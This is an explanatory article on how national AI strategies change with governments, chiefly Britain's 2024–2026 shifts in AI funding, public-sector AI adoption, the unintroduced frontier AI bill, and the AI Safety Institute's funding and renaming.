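# How national AI strategies change with the government: safety commitments and AI in public services

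## National AI strategies and how a new government changes them

A national AI strategy is a government's stated goals for artificial intelligence (AI) and the money, bodies and rules it hopes to use to reach them. By most accounts, Canada published the first in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had one by the end of 2025.

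New governments often rewrite the AI strategies they inherit. Between 2024 and 2026, several put less weight on reducing severe risks from advanced AI and more on using AI in public services, often in the hope of saving money. Britain and the United States later partly reversed this shift. The timing alone does not show that elections caused it, because these governments also had budgets to balance and were all reacting to the same technology.

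### What a strategy contains

Faveri and Bhasin count a document as a national AI strategy only if it deals strictly with AI and covers the whole country. This excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector. The rule works well for building a dataset, but it is too narrow for following a change of government, because a minister can cancel a strategy's funding without withdrawing the document. A wider definition covers goals, budgets, the institutions that do the work, rules, and promises to other countries.

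The goals of national AI strategies tend to be similar. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support national research, 61 aim to build national capacity, and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and 15 include national security. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) covers policy instruments. In its sample, 95% of strategies fund research, 55% provide for direct investment in AI companies, and 55% include international agreements.

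The two counts of regulation seem to contradict each other. *Strategic Alignment Patterns* reports regulatory frameworks in 75% of strategies, whereas Faveri and Bhasin find a focus on legislation and regulation in fewer than 30 of 74. The samples differ, and the thresholds probably do too, since a government can mention a regulatory framework without planning to pass a law. Any claim that a new government has "dropped" regulation is uncertain for the same reason, because it depends on how much regulation the previous government had actually planned.

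Parts of a national AI strategy can apparently lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. Ferenczy (2025), in *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, examined 22 goals in Hungary's 2020 strategy and found public financial data for only half of them. Three projects accounted for 98% of the documented funding. Work on the strategy had also fragmented after the government reorganised its ministries, and the reviews due every two years had not taken place.

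### Safety, adoption, and two things that are neither

A safety commitment is a promise of money, law, staff or international cooperation to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is an example. The government founded it in 2023 to monitor the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recount. Public-sector adoption is the use of AI by government departments and public services in their own work. Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service, which runs from 2025 to 2027, is about nothing else. (Faveri and Bhasin exclude it from their count, as a plan for one sector.)

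News reports often lump safety commitments and the use of AI in public services together with industry subsidies and research compute, the computing capacity on which scientists train and run AI models. Governments add to the confusion by putting all four in one document. Hungary's strategy includes an accelerator centre for start-ups (a subsidy), a five-petaflop supercomputer (compute) and a research cluster on the use of AI by public bodies (adoption). Its planned knowledge centre for regulation and ethics comes closest to safety, but it covers those subjects in general and does not focus on catastrophic risks. Similarly, Faveri and Bhasin find "ethical AI use" in 68 of 74 strategies, but the term mostly means privacy, transparency and trust, which a government can honour without spending anything on severe risks.

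The distinction between these kinds of promise matters when judging a funding cut. The AI funds that Britain's new government cancelled in 2024 were for computing, so the cut hurt safety only to the extent that safety researchers would have used the machines. The categories overlap slightly, since a body that tests models for dangerous abilities may also advise departments on which tools to buy, but one can usually tell which kind of promise a government has kept or broken.

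### Ways to change a strategy, from quick to slow

How fast a government can act depends mostly on who else has to agree. A new prime minister or president can replace advisers on the first day because nobody else has to agree. The next leader can replace them again, but advisers who have left for other jobs take their knowledge with them.

Next, a new government can stop projects that its predecessor announced but never signed contracts for, simply by not signing. Cancelling saves little once the state has bought the machines, and breaking a contract may mean paying compensation. Reviving a cancelled project is harder than cancelling it, because a later government has to find the money again while every other department is competing for it, and the team and site may be gone by then.

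In the United States, much AI policy has rested on executive orders, the directives by which a president instructs federal agencies. As Thrower (2017) points out in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, later administrations can easily change these orders. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025. Revoking an order ends the instruction but does not undo the guidance and reports that agencies have already produced. In the formal model of *Persistent Unilateral Action*, an order can change policy permanently if it strengthens interest groups that then resist its repeal. On this view, an order on AI testing would be more likely to survive if companies had come to value the tests.

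Renaming or moving a body takes somewhat longer, because staff, budgets and buildings have to follow. A British prime minister can still reassign responsibilities among departments without a vote in Parliament. A name is easy to change and restore, so a change in the body's work matters more. When the British government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, readers had to ask whether its work had changed too.

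Political scientists who count agency terminations must first decide what qualifies as one. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counts a US agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, but not if it was only renamed or moved whole into a larger agency. He also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, because ending them takes a vote of the legislature, where they have had time to build support. The survival of most of the new AI institutes may therefore depend partly on how they were created. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows every Swedish executive agency between 1960 and 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove constraints that their predecessors built in.

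A government's failure to introduce a promised law is the hardest change to put a date on, because no act or announcement marks the point at which a delay becomes a reversal. Ritchie and colleagues note that the British government that took office in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of frontier AI and had not yet done so when they wrote in 2025. Ministers can in principle introduce the bill whenever they like, but they need parliamentary time, and companies will meanwhile have made their plans without the rule.

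Passing a new law is the slowest route and therefore the most durable. A later government that opposes the law needs a majority to repeal it. Without one, it can still withhold the money and staff needed to carry the law out, so even a statute offers less protection than it appears to.

### Three explanations

The new governing party may want something different from the old one, or it may want to look different, and these two motives leave different evidence.

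Parties carry out much of what they promise. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked 18,743 pledges from 12 countries, counting only statements whose fulfilment could later be tested. By that standard, "we will pass a law on frontier models" would count as a pledge, but "we will lead the world in AI" would not. Governing parties at least partly kept 59% of their pledges, and British ones, which governed alone with majorities in the period studied, kept 86%. The odds of fulfilment in majority coalitions were only about a third of those in single-party majority governments. The published version, by Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017), extends the data to more than 20,000 pledges and also rejects the view that parties usually break their promises. A change in AI policy that a party announced in its manifesto is therefore quite likely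 to reflect what the party wanted, while a change that no manifesto mentioned needs another explanation.

A party can keep its promises in government and still differ little from its opponents. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition were also at least partly fulfilled, some of them presumably because any government would have done the same. Studies that compare left and right directly find smaller differences. Imbeau, Pétry and Lamari (2001), in *Left-right party ideology and government policies*, combined 693 estimates from 43 studies and could not distinguish the average correlation between governing party and policy from zero, though some conditions made an effect much more likely. *Does the Left spend more?* (2021), with 800 estimates on public spending alone, reports a small positive effect of left-wing government. Potrafke (2016), in *Partisan Politics*,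 reviewed about 100 studies of rich democracies and concluded that party differences in economic policy were clear until the 1990s and have weakened since, but persist in areas such as privatisation and deregulation. None of this work concerns AI, and it is not obvious that AI safety is a left-right issue, but the findings are a reason not to assume that a change of governing party will change policy.

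The evidence that politicians want to look different is more striking. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) followed British executive agencies, which deliver services at arm's length from ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were not at greater risk, and the replacements performed no better. The earlier minister may well have come from the same party. In Lewis's American data, 251 of 426 agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, or 59% (the article prints 62%). The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It more than tripled when control of both the White House and Congress had passed from one party to the other.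 If the same happens to AI bodies, their names and logos would probably change while their work largely continued.

A finance minister who has to find savings will cut what is easiest to cut, which in AI policy is money announced but not yet spent, whichever party announced it. Adopting AI in public services appeals to the same minister because its advocates present it as a way to save money. However, their figures usually describe time savings, meaning the staff hours that a tool frees. These become cashable savings, meaning a fall in government spending, only if somebody then reduces a budget.

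Direct evidence that economic downturns lead governments to close public bodies is weak. In Lewis's data, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with a roughly 8% higher risk of termination, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. He also warns against accepting thrift as the reason for a closure without question, since one party may regard as indispensable an expense that another calls frivolous. In research on welfare cuts, Bandau and Ahrens's *The impact of partisanship in the era of retrenchment* found that studies measuring what citizens are entitled to were four times more likely to detect a party effect than studies measuring social spending. Party differences over AI could likewise appear in rules rather than spending, if two parties spend the same total but only one binds developers by law.

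Outside events, such as a new model, a scare, or pressure from a powerful ally, reach every capital at about the same time, which fits the similarity of the strategies well. *Political parties' ideological bias and convergence in economic outcomes* offers further support, finding that left-wing and right-wing governments in 71 democracies delivered converging growth, inflation and inequality between 1995 and 2019. Faveri and Bhasin caution that similar policies may come from imitation or coercion, but also from governments independently reaching the same answer. They also describe "divergence-within-convergence", in which countries share high-level language but differ in how they carry it out.

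The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious example of such an event. Britain had preferred to leave AI to its existing regulators, but in 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) without a change of governing party. The effect of ChatGPT is hard to separate from that of a new prime minister, though, because Rishi Sunak had taken office only weeks before the release.

### Why the comparison includes governments that stayed

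If a study includes only countries where the government changed, every shift in AI strategy it finds will follow a change of government, so the pattern can't show that the change caused the shift. That would require knowing what the old government would have done had it stayed in office. The closest available comparison is a similar country whose government stayed in office over the same months. If that government moved in the same direction, the election elsewhere probably mattered less than it seemed to, whereas if it kept its existing strategy, there is stronger evidence that the election made a difference.

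Potrafke explains why even large statistical studies don't prove that a change of government causes a change in policy. Policies influence who wins the next election, so causation may run the other way, and some third factor may drive both the policy and the vote. Reverse causation is probably a small worry for AI, because few voters choose a government for its AI strategy. A third factor is a serious worry, because a stagnant economy can both bring down a government and leave its successor without money for AI.

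Britain in 2024 and the United States and South Korea in 2025 got a new governing party. Canada in 2025 and Britain in 2026 got a new prime minister from the party already in power. Having both kinds of change helps separate the effects of party from those of new leadership, because in the second kind the party stays roughly constant but the new leader may still want to look different. Australia re-elected its government in 2025. There are too few cases for a statistical test, so the comparison depends on what the party had promised beforehand, whether the money was already spent, and whether the work continued under its new name.

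Countries also affect one another's AI strategies. A partisan change of course on AI by an American president is an outside event for every other country, so part of what looks like a common trend may result from a single election.

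## Britain in 2024: cancelled computing funds and a plan for AI in public services

Before Britain's general election of July 2024, Labour promised to control frontier AI more tightly than the Conservatives had. Its manifesto, quoted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026), pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said that Labour would give the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a basis in law and compel frontier companies to release their safety data, according to the newsletter Transformer.

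Labour then won a large majority, and British governments with one have usually kept their pledges, so there was good reason to expect a law.

The wording softened within two weeks of the vote. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out, announces the bills a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. Euronews (2024) reported that on 17 July 2024 the King announced only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Nover, in *From Sunak to Starmer*, reported that the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, had been set to introduce an AI bill that day, but that it was dropped from the speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, found nothing in the speech or its briefing notes about what the law would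 contain.

### The £1.3 billion

In early August the government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of this, £800 million was for an "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which could do a billion billion calculations a second. The university expected it to be 50 times faster than any computer then in the country. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers that researchers and small companies can apply to use. A separate £300 million for the Resource was not cut because the government had already distributed it, as City AM noted in *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

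Only part of the cancelled money was specifically for AI, though much of the coverage described the whole sum as AI funding. The Edinburgh supercomputer was intended for climate models, drug discovery and engineering as well as AI. The government's own AI plan, published five months later, classed exascale computing as "non-AI high-performance computing" and excluded it from the review. By that classification, well over half of the cut fell on general science.

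The two parties disagreed about whether the money had ever been available. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the Conservatives had created in 2023, told BBC News for *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* that the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative spokesman, replied that officials had been expecting DSIT to underspend that year. Both statements can be true. An underspend is money left over in a single financial year, while a supercomputer takes several years to build and many more to run, so most of the £800 million would still have had to come from later budgets. In the reply the BBC reported, Griffith did not claim that anyone had secured that later funding.

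Kyle later overstated this argument. In November 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he complained to a parliamentary committee about having to apologise for the decision and said that the project "did not exist in the first place". But Computer Weekly's *Labour axes £1.3bn AI funding promised by the Conservatives* traces the £800 million to the 2023 Budget, which followed an official review of the country's computing needs. DSIT itself had announced the Edinburgh machine in October 2023, and the university had since spent £31 million on a building for it, although there was no budget for the computer.

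This made the project easy to cancel. DSIT lost nothing it had been counting on, and the university was left with an empty building. Technology companies and scientists objected loudly. One businessman called the decision "idiotic", and the trade body techUK wanted new proposals quickly. *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment*, in Times Higher Education, compared the cancellation to HS2, the high-speed railway that an earlier government had cut short.

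The government's stated reason was the state of the public finances. That same week the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had claimed that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion gap. Saving money is a convincing explanation for a decision made four weeks after an election, before ministers had settled any budget of their own, but it explains less well why they still had not revived the supercomputer by December. In the autumn the Treasury raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5%, as Kyle told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He put the budget at £13 billion, so the increase was roughly £1 billion a year. Much of that was needed for existing programmes and rising costs, but the supercomputer was by then competing with other research for a growing budget.

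### What Reuters reported, and on whose word

In a Reuters analysis later in August, Martin Coulter described the cancellation as part of a larger change. He wrote that Labour was drawing up a cheaper AI strategy that put public-sector use of AI ahead of direct investment in industry. Later accounts of Britain's change of course draw on the same events, so it matters which claims came from named sources.

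The central claim comes from three unnamed people close to DSIT, who said Kyle wanted public services to adopt AI to improve efficiency and cut costs, while the government reduced its direct investment in companies. They also said that in July Kyle had sacked Nitarshan Rajkumar, a senior policy adviser who had co-founded AISI. Rajkumar announced the departure on social media but did not mention a dismissal. New ministers often bring in their own advisers, but Jordan Sullivan of the lobby group Startup Coalition called the departure a "huge loss" to the civil service.

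The claim about Labour's motive came from only one source, a person close to DSIT, who told Coulter that "Labour always needs to somehow look different to the Tories" and that reining in work on AI safety and existential risk was an easy way to do it. The same person said the government might drop AISI's planned San Francisco office.

Two other unnamed people had attended a Downing Street meeting where around ten venture capital investors discussed the strategy. They said the meeting dealt mainly with how government could use AI to improve public services, but also covered university spinouts and hiring from abroad. One of them complained of "a serious scaling back of ambition" and thought that Kyle saw AI as "an easy source of savings".

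A government spokesperson replied that ministers recognised AI's power to transform the country and remained committed to using it for growth and opportunity. The reply that Coulter printed does not address Rajkumar, the San Francisco office or AISI. Kyle had separately told the *Financial Times* about plans for "a bold approach".

Some of this proved correct, as adoption in public services did become a main theme of the strategy. The reported retreat from investing in companies did not last, since by January 2026 the government had set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI firms. It is much harder to confirm that ministers wanted to look different from the Conservatives, and the government's choice of adviser counts against it. Kyle chose Matt Clifford to write the new strategy. Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, had been chief organiser of the AI Safety Summit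 that Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A minister whose main aim was to break with Sunak's AI policy would hardly have chosen him. Kyle also told MPs that the Conservatives had been right to create DSIT. The source's account of why ministers talked less about safety could still be right, but one person's opinion is weak evidence for it.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

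Clifford's report, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January 2025, about four months later than Coulter's source had expected. It has 50 recommendations. The first 30 cover computing, data, skills and regulation, which Clifford calls foundations. The next 19 are about getting the public and private sectors to use AI, and the last is about building up British companies at the frontier.

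For public services, Clifford recommended a method called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". It addresses the complaint that departments were already using AI well in places, but on a small scale and without learning from one another.

Scanning means finding out what AI can do and matching it to problems in public services. Clifford wanted an AI lead for each of the government's five "missions" (its broad goals, such as economic growth), a central team to follow the technology, and regular talks with suppliers so they would know what the state was likely to buy.

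In the pilot stage, officials build or buy something small, test it and publish the results. Clifford proposed releasing small sums quickly, with checks that become stricter as a contract grows, because the usual purchasing process takes too long for a trial that may fail. He also proposed paying technical staff at least 75% of the private-sector rate.

Clifford thought the government was weakest at spreading successful pilots beyond the organisations that ran them. One hospital can test a scanning tool out of its own budget, but other hospitals don't benefit. Clifford therefore asked for central money, national tenders, and software that other bodies could reuse. The model was the National Health Service's AI Diagnostic Fund, which had given £21 million to twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts.

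The method sensibly puts testing before spending. Its weak point is the step from pilot to scale, where somebody has to decide that a pilot has failed and stop it. Clifford asked for "robust evaluation" but set no threshold that a tool must pass. Most of the benefits the plan lists are time savings, such as assistants that free up to a fifth of an employee's day. The plan does not explain how a department would turn those hours into lower spending.

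The plan contains less on safety than on adoption, but Clifford did recommend that the government keep funding and expanding AISI, and called it "essential to act quickly" to make clear how the law would treat frontier models. Clifford thought any such law should protect the trust AISI had built with the companies whose models it tested. The plan therefore contains more on safety than TechRepublic suggested in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, which said the plan made little mention of the subject.

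Ministers replied the same day in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). They intended to accept the recommendations on adoption in full. They agreed only in part to a few others, including a licensed collection of British media for training AI and new visa routes for graduates of top foreign universities. They agreed with Clifford on frontier AI and added two promises, both due in spring 2025. DSIT would consult on a law to protect the public from the critical risks of the next generation of models, and the government intended to make AISI a statutory body. Six months after the King's Speech, Labour was still formally committed to what it and Kyle had offered before the election.

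The reorganisation of government went further than the change in policy. Over the summer of 2024, Starmer let Kyle move digital teams from elsewhere in Whitehall into DSIT to form a "digital centre" that would build services for the rest of the state. Kyle told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that no other department had been allowed a significant reorganisation. He described the earlier DSIT as broadly a funding body that never had to think about citizens. Now it ran the government's website and login system. Public services had become a good part of DSIT's work, and a department's work shapes how its ministers spend their time.

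Starmer turned the preference into a general rule that no official should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The announcement came with a review of digital spending that the Treasury had commissioned in August 2024, the month of the computing cuts. By then the government was citing an estimate that digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year.

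### Thirty-eight actions out of fifty

On 29 January 2026 ministers published a progress report, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), in which they counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. A public dashboard shows the status of each action. In *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, The Stack attributes the dashboard to the prime minister's data science team.

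The government was therefore assessing its own progress. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *AI report card update* (2026), graded the result "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and pointed out that only half of the recommendations on regulation had been met. Work was still under way on "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. The trade body techUK welcomed the update but titled its response *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026).

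A more basic problem is that the number gives every action the same weight. Appointing an AI lead for each mission counts for as much as multiplying public computing capacity by twenty. The government's original replies also often committed it only to publishing a strategy or exploring an idea, which a department can do on time without changing anything in a hospital or a council office. A score of 38 is evidence that the government was busy with the plan, but it is little help in judging whether public services had improved.

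The examples in the progress report give a better idea. Under the heading of AI in government, ministers listed four tools:

- Minute, which writes up meetings, supported 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities.
- Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, was due to reach all English councils by spring 2026.
- A tool to help planners decide applications was out to tender, with regional trials planned for May 2026.
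- AI tutors for schools were at the stage of announced trials.

A year after the plan, one of the four was in regular use outside the team that built it, on a modest scale. The strongest result was in health, where AI was assisting with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The AI Diagnostic Fund, which the Conservative government set up in 2023, paid for this. In the same report, ministers acknowledged that their predecessors had started piloting AI and claimed credit for scaling it up.

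DSIT, the department in charge of AI adoption, planned only small savings in its own budget, which gave other departments reason to be cautious about how much AI would save them. In *Work of the Secretary of State* (December 2025), the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee observed that DSIT had promised efficiency gains of only £32 million a year by 2028–29, which she calculated as less than 0.5% of its budget. DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, expected savings from combining the back offices of merged bodies and organising international work better, with some from the department's own use of digital tools.

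### The supercomputer comes back

Clifford had urged ministers to decide on exascale computing "as soon as possible". In January 2025, as a stopgap, they extended the life of Archer2, the existing national supercomputer in Edinburgh, until November 2026. In the June 2025 spending review, Reeves confirmed £750 million for a new national supercomputer in the city.

That is £50 million less than the Conservatives had announced, and inflation makes the real gap somewhat wider. More importantly, this time the Treasury had provided for the money. Edinburgh may not get the same machine, since in the January 2026 report the UK Government calls it the "next national supercomputer" and does not use the word exascale. The interruption officially lasted about ten months, but its effect on research may last longer.

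In August 2024 ministers withdrew £500 million from the AI Research Resource, the smaller of the two cancelled funds. In January 2025 they agreed to expand the Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, which Clifford noted need not cost twenty times as much, since hardware improves. A year later they put the commitment to public computing at £2 billion, though it is unclear from the report whether that total includes the £750 million for Edinburgh. The Resource's new machine in Bristol, Isambard-AI, opened in July 2025, and the government planned to increase the capacity of the Resource's Cambridge site sixfold by spring 2026.

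### The bill that never arrived

Ministers had put off the promised law twice by the time AISI was renamed in early 2025. Kyle had repeated the commitment to legislate on 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech, in a statement that PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) quotes. Ministers then planned a short bill for that autumn. According to Computing's *IT Essentials*, it would have required companies developing frontier models to share them with AISI.

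In March 2025, TechRepublic reported critics' fears that Starmer's government was holding back its AI bill to please Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House that January. American pressure may well explain the delays of 2025, but it cannot explain the government's first retreat, when ministers took the bill out of the King's Speech nearly four months before Trump won the election.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. When MPs asked how her aims differed from his, she said they were "completely in alignment". Her three priorities, which did not include severe risks from frontier AI, were economic growth, better public services, and a combination of children's online safety and skills for work.

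The government's statements about the bill weakened in the same months. In November a minister told the House of Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any such bill (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 3 December Kendall told MPs that she did not expect an "overarching" AI bill in the next session, and that the government would rather legislate on particular issues such as protecting children online (Hersey, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, 2025). The trade magazine Influence reported this as the bill being scrapped (*December AI policy update*, 2025).

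Labour had promised a narrow AI law for a handful of companies, not an overarching one like the European Union's. Kendall's answer ruled out only the overarching law, so she could still have been planning the narrow one. But there is no sign that she was. The progress report of January 2026 mentions neither the consultation due in spring 2025 nor the plan to make AISI a statutory body.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, which put off the law for another session. According to DLA Piper's *UK* (2026), the closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, in sandboxes across the economy. The sandboxes would loosen rules under supervision but place no duty on the companies that build the most powerful models. When a new prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026, Labour had been in office for two years and had still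 not introduced the law.

The government did act on the other half of the same manifesto sentence, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. This offence had three advantages that a law on frontier models lacked: ministers could add it to a bill already going through Parliament, no powerful company stood to lose much by it, and few politicians would have wanted to vote against it.

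### Reversal, delay and continuity

In September 2024, the think tank AEI wrote in *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* that Britain's AI strategy had "sharply turned" under Starmer, and asked whether the country was giving up its lead on safety to become a user of AI at home. That was a fair reading of the summer's news, given the cancelled funds and the reports about Rajkumar.

That account fits the next two years less well. The computing cuts turned out to be a delay, though an expensive one for Edinburgh. AISI kept its funding and had more than 100 researchers by January 2026. Labour expanded the Conservative project of using AI in public services and put a department in charge of it. When Kyle appeared before MPs in December 2024, George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, welcomed the "continuity of mission".

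Most of the policy Labour reversed was its own. The Conservatives had passed no binding law on frontier models. Labour promised one but didn't introduce it, so after two years of Labour government the law for frontier developers was much as Sunak had left it. If the Conservatives had won in 2024, the rules on frontier models would probably have looked similar in July 2026. The change of governing party affected what the public had been led to expect, and perhaps how much ministers talked about severe risks, but it had very little effect on what the companies had to do.

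This also limits how far the party's preferences can explain the shift. If Labour had cared little about frontier regulation, it could have left it out of the manifesto, and few voters would have noticed. More likely, Labour meant the promise at the time but then gave priority to growth, the public finances and, from January 2025, relations with Washington. Studies of election pledges usually wait until the end of a parliament before counting one as broken. The next general election is not due until 2029, so Starmer's successor inherited an unfulfilled promise of binding regulation that could still be kept.

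## Britain's AI Safety Institute and the AI summits after 2024

In July 2024 Labour inherited the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and a set of safety agreements with other governments and AI companies. Closing AISI would have meant dismantling an organisation that already had researchers, money and access to the leading companies' models, whereas the promised law on frontier developers would lapse if ministers did nothing.

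### What the Conservatives built

AISI grew out of a programme for adopting AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its aims included "broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models", partly through public procurement. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, and the government shifted the taskforce's focus to safety too. The person it put in charge, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had warned against a rush to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The government therefore moved money from AI adoption towards safety without an election.

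The taskforce needed access to the companies' models, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how Sunak got it. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, raised the dangers of their products, and persuaded each of them to let officials test new models before release, but the details were not settled. Officials first asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request when they found they could run their tests through a chat interface. Officials also got the companies to agree not to keep logs of the tests, since a company that could watch them might adjust a model to pass. AISI's access has depended on the companies' goodwill ever since.

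In November 2023 Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union, backed the Bletchley Declaration. It recognised particular risks from frontier AI, for example in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that countries needed to work together on safety, but it imposed no duties. Governments and companies also agreed to test models together, an international panel began work on a regular report on the science, and other countries offered to host further summits. Sunak also turned the taskforce into AISI, the first government institute of its kind.

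The AI Safety Institute (AISI) originally had a broad remit. Sunak wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", as quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He did not want a law, and for the Conservatives AISI was partly an alternative to regulation. When a Commons committee asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether she would bring in an AI bill that session, she said no and replied that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety", according to the transcript published by UK Parliament.

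*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes how the AI Safety Institute (AISI) tests a model. The institute runs automated benchmarks of hundreds of questions for a quick reading, then has specialists in a particular threat probe the model with detailed scenarios. It also runs "human uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials. Novices or computer science students use a model while attempting a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure how much it helps them. AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. It never certifies a model as safe, and it keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material.

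### Money and staff up to July 2026

The £100 million was a single sum for both the taskforce and the institute that followed it. In January 2025, TIME still gave that figure as AISI's public funding and said it was around ten times the American institute's budget. If the money had to last until March 2025, it came to about £50 million a year.

For 2025–26, the first full financial year that Labour planned, DSIT gave AISI £66 million. This was less than half a per cent of the department's £13.9 billion research budget, but more than the Conservatives' sum would have provided per year by that calculation. In the June 2025 spending review, Reeves set aside another £240 million for AISI as part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported.

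Whether the £240 million is an increase depends on how many years it covers. Barker (2025), in *Spending Review*, reported that the £2 billion runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share is spread over the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, slightly less than in 2025–26 even before inflation. In June 2026, however, the AI Security Institute's website still listed its funding as £66 million a year. Treasury money may be arriving unevenly, or the website may have been out of date. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's backing at £360 million, which must cover several years.

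Most of the growth in staff came after the election. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had more than 30 that May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and more than 100 by January 2026. The New York Times counted a total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but according to AISI's website, it had more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy and operations teams. Pay is an obstacle to hiring more. Salaries below senior leadership are capped at £145,000, and some staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

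It is harder to trace what happened to the planned office in San Francisco. The AI Security Institute announced it on 20 May 2024 as a way to recruit, work closely with the American institute and meet more of the wider research community. It was due to open that summer, but in those same months Coulter's source said that ministers might drop it. Staff there would have earned market rates, which Coulter put at more than $100,000 each.

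Whether the San Francisco office ever opened is unclear. Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote their review of its first year a week before the new network of institutes met in the city. They mentioned the meeting but no office there. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) does not mention one either, nor did the account of AISI's organisation on its website in June 2026. These omissions are only weak evidence that the office never opened, but AISI would probably have listed a base near the leading AI companies among its achievements.

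### From safety to security

Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including "open" ones that anybody can download.

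The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that DSIT dealt with these elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly).

In the letter, Kyle also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, although the new name seemed to leave out the first kind. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, the series that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and said the country could not ignore these risks.

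On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the two would explore how Claude could make public information and services more accessible, and that the government would draw on Anthropic's data about how people use AI at work. The announcement mentioned no money, and ministers hoped to sign similar agreements with other companies. AISI was already testing Anthropic's models, so the government now hoped to use models whose risks it was assessing.

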